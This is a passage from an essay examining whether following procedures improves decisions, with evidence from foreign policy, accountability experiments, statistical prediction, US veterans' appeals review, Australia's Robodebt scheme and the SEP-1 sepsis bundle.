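Friedman and Zeckhauser make a more basic objection in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*. To test which procedures lead to better foreign policy, researchers need to know which decisions advanced the national interest, and no objective measure of that exists. Eight servicemen died in Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, and the failure also affected national morale and America's reputation. There is no agreed way to add up these effects or to weigh them against his success at Camp David.

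Friedman and Zeckhauser's counterexample to careful procedure is Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who was known for relying on instinct. In 1973 most of his advisers thought it foolish to attack Israel, which had stronger conventional forces. Sadat dismissed a war minister who refused to draw up plans, and hid the early planning from his National Defense Council because he knew its members thought the idea infeasible. He believed that capturing a small piece of territory would open the way to negotiations, and Friedman and Zeckhauser judge that he foresaw the consequences better than his advisers did. He would presumably score badly on the seven symptoms. But by one account he put the chance of success no higher than 30%, and one success at such odds is weak evidence of how often instinct beats deliberation.

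They propose comparing a leader's predictions with those of colleagues who had similar information, which requires no judgement about the national interest. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, Barack Obama put the chance that bin Laden was there at 50%, while the estimates he had received averaged 69%. The raid succeeded, but on this measure his lower estimate counts slightly against his foresight. A single prediction is also weak evidence, but with enough predictions, researchers could use the same comparison to test procedures.

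Outside foreign policy, good procedure may be too common to explain who succeeds. Kelman and colleagues interviewed 20 heads of US federal agencies and offices, ten whom experts on government had nominated as outstanding and ten drawn mostly at random. The interviews averaged more than three hours and covered each executive's hardest decision, sources of advice, and times when new information had changed their mind. Both groups came close to the careful style that Janis recommended. The outstanding executives differed from the others more in valuing decisiveness than in how carefully they decided, and Kelman and colleagues suggest that government may suffer from "paralysis by analysis" at least as much as from groupthink.

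The sample is tiny, the executives were describing their own conduct, and the researchers did not originally set out to study decisiveness. Still, if nearly all senior officials consult widely and invite dissent, these habits cannot distinguish the best officials from the rest (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), even if any official who gave them up would decide much worse.

### Experiments on procedure

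Experimenters can randomly assign volunteers, unlike presidents, to deliberate well or badly, and can give them problems with known answers. In a 1952 experiment by Maier and Solem, which Kelman and colleagues describe, only one member of each group had the right answer. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76% of the groups answered correctly, compared with 36% when the leader was inactive. A 2001 meta-analysis of mostly laboratory studies found that every feature of group process that theorists expected to help correlated positively with decision quality.

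Laboratory tests of groupthink have been less clear. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes an experiment in which Flowers trained some leaders to be open to suggestions and others to press for their own view. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions to a school personnel problem and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew one another made no difference to either measure, although Janis had made group cohesion central to his theory. Both are measures of procedure, so they do not show that teams with open leaders chose better solutions.

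Some careful procedures may even do slight harm. Intelligence analysts can use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they list several explanations and check the evidence against each. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite an experiment by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) indicating that this method may slightly reduce the accuracy of analysts' estimates.

Another group of experiments varies what people must justify. Under *process accountability* they expect to explain how they reached a judgement, and under *outcome accountability* they expect to answer only for how it turned out. Most psychologists came to favour process accountability, because people who had to explain their methods tended to analyse the evidence more thoroughly.

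In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that this advantage depends on the task. In three studies, people made judgements from several pieces of information, or cues. Process accountability consistently produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue contributed separately to the answer, as when a flat's rent rises by a fixed amount for each extra room. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on another, as when two medicines are safe alone but dangerous together. Having to justify their method helped people work out how much each cue counted, but this analysis is of little use when the cues interact.

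In tasks of the second kind, people may do better by remembering similar cases, and having to give reasons could push them away from a method that works but is hard to explain. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested this in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* and found that having to give reasons made people's judgments neither more nor less accurate.

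*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) notes that most earlier experiments used stable tasks, such as judging other people's attitudes or negotiating an agreement, in which good practice fairly reliably leads to good results. The study therefore used a ten-month forecasting tournament, which randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for following best practice, and the gap grew over time. One plausible reason is that people judged on results can drop a recommended method once it stops working. But forecasters accountable for their methods shared more useful knowledge with others, and those accountable for both had some of each advantage.

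This fits Holmstrom's principle that conduct and results are worth using together when each provides information the other lacks. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* criticizes the experiments for ignoring what people infer from the way they are held accountable. An employee who has to justify every step may conclude that the manager doesn't trust them, whereas a volunteer in a one-hour experiment has little reason to care.

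### Fixed rules against expert judgement

The strongest evidence that a procedure can improve decisions comes from scoring rules, the most rigid kind of procedure, which combine the same facts in the same way every time. For example, a rule might predict whether a prisoner will reoffend by adding points for age and previous convictions. Researchers can check the rule's predictions and an expert's against the outcomes of hundreds of cases, so the soundness of the rule is far easier to measure than that of a cabinet meeting.

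In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology, and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in many of the rest. The usual advantage of rules was therefore modest, but a rule is normally much cheaper than an expert.

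The difference can be larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Nathan Kuncel and colleagues compared formulas with people who weighed the information about each candidate in their heads. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better, even though some of the people knew the jobs and organisations well.

A rule can have better weights than an expert, because statisticians can fit them to past results. But it would often win even with the expert's own weights, simply by applying them consistently. Suppose an admissions tutor generally gives exam marks twice as much weight as references, but also varies from day to day with fatigue or with the quality of the previous candidate. If these variations have nothing to do with how well the candidates will perform, then

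accuracy of the tutor = accuracy of the tutor's usual weighting × √(share of the variation in the tutor's ratings that comes from that weighting)

Accuracy here means the correlation with later performance. If the tutor's usual weighting would achieve a correlation of 0.5 without noise, but half of the variance in the ratings is noise, the tutor achieves only 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35. A formula that used the same weighting without the noise would achieve 0.5, even though it would contain no knowledge that the tutor lacks.

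In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. The formulas were on average slightly more accurate than the clinicians, with a correlation of 0.31 with the actual diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians.

The equation also shows that consistency cannot correct a poor weighting. Applying a weighting consistently can remove noise, but if the weighting is unrelated to performance, even perfect consistency gives a correlation of zero. If the weighting favours weaker candidates, a tutor who applies it more consistently will choose worse.

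The equation also treats the expert's departures from the rule as noise, when some of them may reflect facts that the rule leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a particular evening, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. An expert who could reliably recognise such exceptions would beat the formula, but people also see exceptions where there are none. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against the rules when the information included an interview, even though one might expect an interview to help them notice such exceptions.

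## Does following the rules make official decisions correct?

Anyone using Meehl's formula can set it aside after learning about the broken leg, but officials often can't set aside a rule. A benefits officer who thinks a rule leads to the wrong decision for a particular claimant usually has to apply it. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why rules produce errors even when officials apply them perfectly, and why obeying them can still be sensible.

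For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy customers. The ban is *over-inclusive*, because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and *under-inclusive*, because it lets in a diner who shouts. If waiters could always tell who would annoy other customers, they could avoid both errors by turning away only those who would. But a waiter who admits the guide dog because it will annoy nobody is acting on the ban's purpose and no longer treating the ban as a rule. Following a rule means treating it as a reason to act even where it fails to serve its purpose.

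Suppose a benefits rule gives the wrong answer in 80 of every 1,000 claims. If officers may make exceptions, they correct 50 of those errors but also make exceptions in 70 claims that the rule would have decided correctly. That leaves 100 errors, 30 from the rule and 70 from mistaken exceptions. The agency makes fewer errors if it forbids exceptions, even though its officers could have corrected 50 of the 80 that remain. If the officers made only 20 mistaken exceptions, the total would fall to 50 and allowing exceptions would be better. Rules have advantages besides accuracy, such as letting people predict what officials will do.

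In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that organisations need reliable staff and so train them to be devoted to the rules. He thought staff could then lose sight of the rules' purpose, value them for their own sake, and fail to adapt when a case arose that nobody had foreseen. Merton called this the *displacement of goals*, which, unlike gaming, can happen without any reward.

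His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for US citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he was with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag. The case illustrates displacement well but doesn't show how common it is. It may not be a clear instance, since the bureau could have feared that officials who excused one absence would later excuse others for worse reasons.

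### What judges look for

Judges who review official decisions also spend much of their time on procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to hold a hearing before cutting off a person's benefits. According to Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the ruling rested on the premise that agencies would decide more accurately if they gave people procedural rights like those in court.

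*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made that premise a matter of costs and benefits. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped before he could have a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to err and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. The Court gave no formula, but the weighing amounts roughly to requiring a safeguard when

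fall in the error rate × harm from each error > cost of the safeguard per case

If a prior hearing cut wrongful terminations from 10% of cases to 6%, and each one did $15,000 of harm, the hearing would prevent $600 of harm per case (0.04 × $15,000). If it cost $800 per case, it would fail the test. If each wrongful termination did $30,000 of harm, the same hearing would prevent $1,200 of harm per case and pass.

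The Court ruled against Eldridge. It thought that disability decisions usually depended on routine medical reports, to which a hearing would add little, and that disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure after the payments stopped.

The test depends on knowing how often the existing procedure errs, which the two sides disputed. Their figures for how often a later stage reversed the agency ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only people who had pursued their appeals, while the low one included every decision and so treated all unappealed decisions as correct. Claimants could also submit new evidence at each stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence available at the time.

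When American judges rule that a federal agency has complied with the National Environmental Policy Act, they are not endorsing its decision. The Act requires agencies to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects before going ahead with a major project. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a ski resort, proposed for a national forest in Washington State, that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, provided that it had first studied and disclosed the loss.

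*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made the procedure easier to satisfy. The federal railway regulator had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, after preparing an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court overturned the approval because the statement did not adequately cover the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. The majority told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study, and added that a gap in a statement justifies cancelling an approval only if the agency might have decided differently without it. To apply that condition, judges must consider the decision as well as the procedure.

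### Random checks on veterans' appeals

None of these rulings rested on an experiment, but the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran one by accident. Its Board of Veterans' Appeals is the highest level of appeal inside the department for people dissatisfied with a decision on their benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Board of Veterans' Appeals* (2026). A veteran who loses there can go to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. That court can uphold the decision, reverse it, or *remand* it (send it back to the Board for further work).

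In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the court sent back. A team of full-time attorneys checked a random sample of between 5% and 10% of the judges' draft decisions for legal errors. When the attorneys found an error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, realised that they could test whether the review worked because the drafts the attorneys read were chosen at random. The reviewed and unreviewed decisions should therefore have been alike in everything else, including the difficulty of the case and the ability of the judge. The studies of presidents in crises could not rule out such differences as explanations for their results. The researchers obtained internal data on nearly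 600,000 cases, mostly from 2003 to 2016. One of the four researchers, David Ames, had run the review office and had come to suspect that its work did not help veterans.

The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed or remanded the Board's decisions, and the estimates were precise. Over the same period, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow.

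Expert lawyers read tens of thousands of drafts without improving the results, partly because they objected to so few. According to the Board's recent figures, veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court sends back three quarters of those, 6% of all decisions come back. Suppose reviewers find errors in 6% of drafts and the judges fix every one. If those drafts would otherwise have been no more likely than the rest to come back, the share of reviewed decisions that come back falls only from 6% to about 5.6%.

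With so many cases, the researchers could probably have detected even an effect that small. The real effect should also have been larger, because a draft with an error that lawyers agree on ought to be more likely than average to be sent back by the court. The reviewers must therefore have been missing most of the defects that mattered to the court, or the judges were not correcting the defects the reviewers found.

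There is direct evidence for the first explanation. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and David Marcus report that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate that the court did in the same decisions. The court had an advantage, since a veteran's lawyer had usually pointed out the flaws. But the programme's two aims also conflicted, because each error a reviewer recorded might prevent a remand but also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". Ames and colleagues go further and say that the Board used the programme to pacify Congress "with the appearance of accuracy".

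### What counts as an error

An accuracy rate depends heavily on what the people calculating it count as an error. In 2002, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Veterans' Benefits* that the Board was understating its accuracy because it counted mistakes of format that would never have led the court to reverse or remand a decision.

Two decades later the standard was much more forgiving. Elizabeth Curda, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that reviewers worked through checklists and looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable" (*VA Disability Benefits*, 2023). A reviewer who suspected an error took it to a meeting, where most of the review attorneys and their chief had to agree before it counted. A decision could therefore count as accurate even if four in ten of the attorneys thought the judge's reasoning was inadequate. In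 the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9%.

GAO also found that the rate was hard to verify. One official calculated it, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the raw data for two of the four years GAO examined, and its officials could not reconcile two versions of another set of error data that it supplied. Judges could ignore the reviewers' memoranda, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors. So the second explanation for the programme's failure may also be right.

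Meanwhile, the court was sending back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. The Board objected that this is a poor measure of quality. Most cases are sent back through agreements between the veteran's lawyer and the department's lawyers, which the clerk of the court approves without a judge examining the case. About three quarters of the recorded reasons concern whether the Board explained its decision adequately, a standard that the Board considers subjective. The law may also have changed since the Board decided. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions outright each year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals, and a reversal requires a clear error. GAO replied that, according to court officials, an agreement to send a case back generally involves acknowledging that the department made a factual or legal error or needs more information.

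The Board is right that the 80% covers only decisions that a veteran thought worth contesting. If the court sends back 6% of all decisions and the rest are sound, then 94% are sound, close to the rate the Board reports. But some veterans give up or can't find a lawyer, so nobody knows how many of the decisions they don't contest are defective. *Mathews v. Eldridge* involved the same dispute over the denominator. This dispute doesn't affect the veterans' study's two strongest findings, because one compares randomly chosen groups and the other compares two sets of lawyers reading the same decisions.

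The Board's other objection limits what the study can show. When the court sends a case back for inadequate reasons, it has found that the written explanation does not justify the decision, not that the veteran deserved the benefit. The remand is therefore largely a procedural check too, and the study shows that one procedural check did nothing to reduce failures on another. To learn how many veterans the Board wrongly refused, researchers would have to follow the remanded claims and count how many eventually succeed. Even that count would include claims that succeeded because of new evidence rather than because the Board had made an error.

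The Board has since changed the measure more than the review. Under a written procedure from December 2024, a second official certifies the calculation, and the "accuracy rate" is now called the "quality assurance rate", a name that claims less. Judges must also state on each error memorandum whether they will make the correction. The Board uses their answers to calculate a "compliance rate", which therefore measures what judges say they have done or will do. A later update to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) notes that this rate has so far been high.

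Two of GAO's four recommendations were still open in 2025. One was to study why errors and remands happen, and the Board had hired a consultant for this. The other was to study whether different judges decide similar cases alike, which the Board rejects as a threat to judicial independence. According to Congress Docket's summary, a House bill from June 2025 would require the Board to measure the quality of its decisions and track errors in those the court sends back. PolicySoup's *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee.

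The Board's attorneys, who draft decisions for the judges, now also have less time for each case. Their union, AFGE, puts their quota at 125 cases a year before 2017 and 156 in 2024. The department has raised it again since, according to NOTUS's August 2026 investigation, *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*. In a June 2026 survey of more than 300 Board attorneys, 97% said the new quotas had made errors more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The union commissioned the survey and wants lower quotas, so these answers are weaker evidence than a count of errors would be.

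The department replies that its accuracy is rising. For first decisions on claims, before any appeal to the Board, MeriTalk gives the official accuracy rate as 94.02%, while NOTUS reports that about 83% of claims are free of error. Both figures could be right, because a claim often covers several medical conditions. If officials decide each condition correctly 94% of the time, a claim with three conditions will be entirely correct about 83% of the time (0.94³).

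### Automating a rule

A faulty rule does more damage when a computer applies it, because no official is there to notice a wrong answer. Between September 2023 and August 2024, software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs granted benefits to the families of dead veterans in roughly 8,100 decisions with no human involvement. The department's inspector general checked a sample of them. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated from the sample that at least 8,000 of the decisions had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. Yet in most cases the evidence supported the grant. The inspectors estimated that at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million.

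When nearly every file is defective, finding a defect in one is almost no evidence about whether the decision was correct. An improper payment rate of 2% across 8,100 files would mean about 160 improper payments. Even if all 160 were among the 8,000 defective files, finding a defect would raise the chance that a payment was improper only from 1.98% to 2%.

The department used a special checklist to review these decisions, mainly to check whether the software had read the documents correctly and followed its own rules. The software could pass this test of conformity while breaking the law. After the inspectors presented their preliminary findings in March 2025, the department deleted from its manual the requirement to write a long narrative justifying each decision. This would improve conformity without changing who received benefits. VA OIG also warns that a defect in an automated rule will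 recur until somebody changes the rule. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) describes similar trouble, reported by department employees, with a tool meant to speed up the review of claims. The tool reportedly makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

In Australia, the government claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people under a faulty rule. The welfare agency, Centrelink, based many benefits on what the recipient earned each fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, it looked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax records, dividing it evenly across the fortnights, and comparing the average with the earnings the person had reported.

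Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and live on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual income is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, this becomes $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. This example uses a simplified benefit of $550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would be due only $100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and issues a debt of $5,850, although the person owes nothing.

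Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people need benefits because their earnings vary, so in Schauer's terms the rule was badly over-inclusive. Officials had used averages before, but they had also asked employers for payslips. The new system left recipients to disprove the average, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as the agency had previously sent in a year.

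Checking that the system followed its rules did not stop the practice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, examined the system's business rules and reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. They were accurate only in the sense that the computer had done the intended calculation. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts, but the department did not appeal those cases to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public, and it kept using the rule for everyone else.

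The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that it could not establish a debt by averaging alone. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

A right of appeal protects people who use it, but many people who received Robodebt letters paid without appealing. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) observe a similar problem in American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer and error rates are high. They argue that due process must cover how an institution keeps its decisions accurate across large numbers of cases, as well as the opportunities it gives people who are able to use them. For Robodebt, this could have meant checking a random sample of the debts against payslips before sending any letters.

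### The case against more procedure

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argues that American lawyers turn to procedure too readily, partly because they believe that strict procedures make unelected agencies legitimate and stop industries from capturing their regulators. He counters that people judge a government at least as much by whether it is capable and prompt, and that procedures can help the interests they are meant to restrain. Every extra comment period or lawsuit gives a well-funded company another chance to delay a rule, which benefits those who prefer the existing rules.

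Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had submitted about 81% of the public comments and public interest groups about 4%. The imbalance was even greater in the informal contacts before the agency published its proposals, so removing the formal procedure might leave industry with a larger share of the influence.

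Bagley's defenders and critics also disagree about how much procedures slow the government down. Jason and Susan Yackee (2012) studied several decades of rules from the US Department of the Interior and found little evidence that procedural requirements had seriously obstructed them. John Ruple and Kayla Race (2020) estimated that only about one in 450 decisions under the National Environmental Policy Act ends up in court. These findings may understate the burden, because an agency that fears a lawsuit may write thousands of pages to avoid one, or drop a project before it starts, and neither would appear in a count of lawsuits or completed rules.

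Other defenders value procedure for reasons unrelated to speed. In *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argues that unelected officials owe the public reasons for what they do, and that this duty makes their power more acceptable in a democracy. Robodebt also supports the defenders, because the agency saved time by no longer requesting payslips, which would have exposed many false debts.

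Much of the dispute would be easier to settle if both sides applied the *Mathews* test to each procedure separately and counted harm from delay as one of its burdens. Asking for a payslip takes little effort and catches a specific error. The review of veterans' decisions took up the time of some of the Board's best attorneys for more than a decade and did not measurably reduce remands. Bagley could oppose that review without opposing payslip requests. The test is harder to apply to environmental review, because no randomly chosen set of projects has gone ahead without it, and people disagree about how to weigh the loss of deer against the value of a ski resort.

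### Fair treatment and correct answers

Mashaw objected to the *Mathews* test itself in 1976, because it values a hearing only for the errors it prevents. A person may want to be heard even if the answer will be the same. The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied how much fair procedure matters to people. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who had dealt with the police or the courts in between judged the authorities more by whether the procedure seemed fair to them than by whether they got what they wanted. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to report obeying the law.

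Even with two rounds of interviews, surveys of this kind can't show which way the influence runs, because people who already trust the police may describe the same encounter as fairer. Experiments avoid this problem. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) set students a work target and let some give their opinion of it before the experimenter made the final decision, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late to affect the decision still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke before it was made.

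Results outside the laboratory are mixed. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to either the usual police routine or a script that explained the test and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, although only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. A Scottish trial modelled on this one found no such improvement.

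If fair treatment makes people more willing to accept decisions, it will do so for wrong decisions as well as right ones. The students who spoke after the decision felt better about the target, even though their opinions could not have improved it. An agency could therefore apply a bad rule and still win acceptance by holding courteous hearings. It might then hear less about its mistakes, because people who feel fairly treated have less reason to appeal.

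## Do patients do better when clinical protocols are followed?

It is easier to test whether good procedure leads to good results in hospitals than in benefits agencies, because deaths and infections are easier to count than wrongful refusals. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian sorted the evidence about care into three kinds. *Structure* is the setting, including staff, equipment and organisation. *Process* is what staff do for the patient, and *outcome* is what happens to the patient's health. For a patient with a dangerous infection, the hospital's stock of antibiotics is structure, giving them promptly is process, and survival is an outcome.

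Donabedian expected good structure to make good process more likely, and good process to make good outcomes more likely. But he thought researchers had to establish each link before anyone used one kind of evidence to judge another. Regulators have often skipped this step, partly because process measures are convenient. They are available immediately, staff can use them to see what to change, and they seem fairer than death rates to hospitals that treat very sick people.

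### The sepsis bundle

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In its most dangerous form, septic shock, blood pressure stays low even after treatment with fluids. Since October 2015, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance scheme for older people, has required hospitals to report how often they complete a set of steps called the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1).

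Within three hours, staff must measure lactate (a chemical that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe strain), take blood cultures and give antibiotics. If blood pressure is low or lactate is very high, they must also give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which is more than two litres for most adults. Within six hours, they must repeat the lactate test if the first result was raised. For patients in shock, they must also record a re-examination and, if blood pressure stays low, give vasopressors to raise it.

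The scoring is all-or-nothing. A hospital that gives antibiotics in 20 minutes but repeats the lactate test ten minutes late gets the same score for that patient as one that never gives antibiotics. The sickest patients also need the most steps. If staff complete each step 95% of the time, and their lapses are independent, their care will pass for 86% of the patients who need three steps (0.95³) but only 70% of those who need all seven (0.95⁷).

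Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, studied 590 patients at four American teaching hospitals. Of the 335 whose care complied with SEP-1, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the other 255. Clinicians then read the patients' full records for details that hospital databases usually miss, such as whether the patient was confused on arrival. The researchers added these details and others to their analysis in stages. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of death with compliant care:

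| Patient differences taken into account | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Also the severity of illness | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Also how complicated the case was | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

(The raw counts give 0.71 in the first row. The published 0.60 probably allows for differences between the four hospitals.)

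*Confounding by difficulty* explains why the apparent benefit disappeared. Hard cases lead to both more missed steps and more deaths. Care was compliant for 50% of patients in septic shock and 61% of the others. Patients whose care fell short were less likely to have a fever, an obvious clue to infection, and more likely to be confused or to need a procedure such as intubation. A third of them turned out to be ill mainly from something other than a bacterial infection, compared with a fifth of those whose care was compliant. The same confounding may affect the studies of presidents in crises.

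Doctors may have been right to skip some of the steps. The most common reason for failing SEP-1 was not giving the full volume of fluid in time, and a doctor might reasonably hesitate to give two litres to a patient with heart failure.

The bundle may still reduce deaths, since the study's final interval runs from a 39% reduction in the odds of death to a 91% increase. Among patients in septic shock, the estimate hardly changed, from 0.52 to 0.53, although there were too few of them to rule out chance. The adjustment may also have hidden a real benefit by including bedside procedures that the bundle itself can lead to. The most common was inserting a central line, which doctors often do to give vasopressors, one of the bundle's steps.

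Confounding can also make a protocol look harmful. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, a 2025 systematic review by Ford, Morrison and colleagues, includes a study of patients with low blood pressure at 34 hospitals. In that study, 35.7% of patients died after compliant care and 24.8% after non-compliant care. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds ratio for death fell from 1.61 to 0.72, though the confidence interval still included no effect. The unadjusted death rate may have been higher after compliant care because staff recognised the sickest patients soonest and followed the protocol when treating them.

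Ford and colleagues found 17 studies of SEP-1, none of them randomised and none with a low risk of bias. Of the 12 that compared compliant with non-compliant care, five found significantly fewer deaths with compliant care, at least in some patients. Two of the other seven also estimated that the odds of death were about a quarter lower, but not significantly so, which makes counting significant results a crude method. Still, the pattern is not what one would expect if the bundle saved many lives.

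The largest study in favour of SEP-1, by Sean Townsend and colleagues, matched Medicare patients who had received compliant care with similar patients who had not, and found that mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower in the compliant group. Rhee and colleagues object that the matching did not separate septic shock from milder sepsis, so the groups may have differed in how many patients had septic shock, which makes compliance hardest.

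Researchers can avoid comparing easier-to-treat patients with harder ones by checking whether deaths fell after the measure was introduced. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Lactate testing rose from 62% of patients in the two years before SEP-1 to 78% in the two years after, although it had already been rising. Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospices rose by about as much, so the combined share barely changed, from 20.3% to 20.4%. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics was also rising before SEP-1 and did not rise faster afterwards. The measure may have failed to save lives partly because it had so little effect on antibiotic use, the most important step.

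Stronger evidence for requiring sepsis protocols comes from New York, which has required hospitals to adopt them since 2013. Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared New York with four states that had no such rule. By the end of the study, New York's sepsis death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in the other states. New York started with a higher death rate, so it may have had more room to improve. It also let hospitals write their own protocols, so the result supports having a protocol more than the particular steps in SEP-1. Professional societies and patient groups that favour SEP-1 similarly argue that it has made hospitals pay attention to sepsis.

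Medicare has gone ahead with tying payment to SEP-1 scores. CMS announced in August 2023 that the scores would count, from fiscal 2026, in a programme that withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective* (2026), a summary of the latest payment rule, lists no change to SEP-1. The rule does add an outcome measure, under which hospitals with too many readmissions after sepsis can lose money from fiscal 2030.

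The Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other organisations want to retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals by outcomes instead. Doctors could then depart from the bundle when a patient needs something else, but the confounding would remain. A hospital that admits harder cases will have more deaths, and if ordinary databases omit much of what makes a case hard, regulators who use them to compare hospitals won't be able to adjust fully for the difference.

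### A protocol that stopped being necessary

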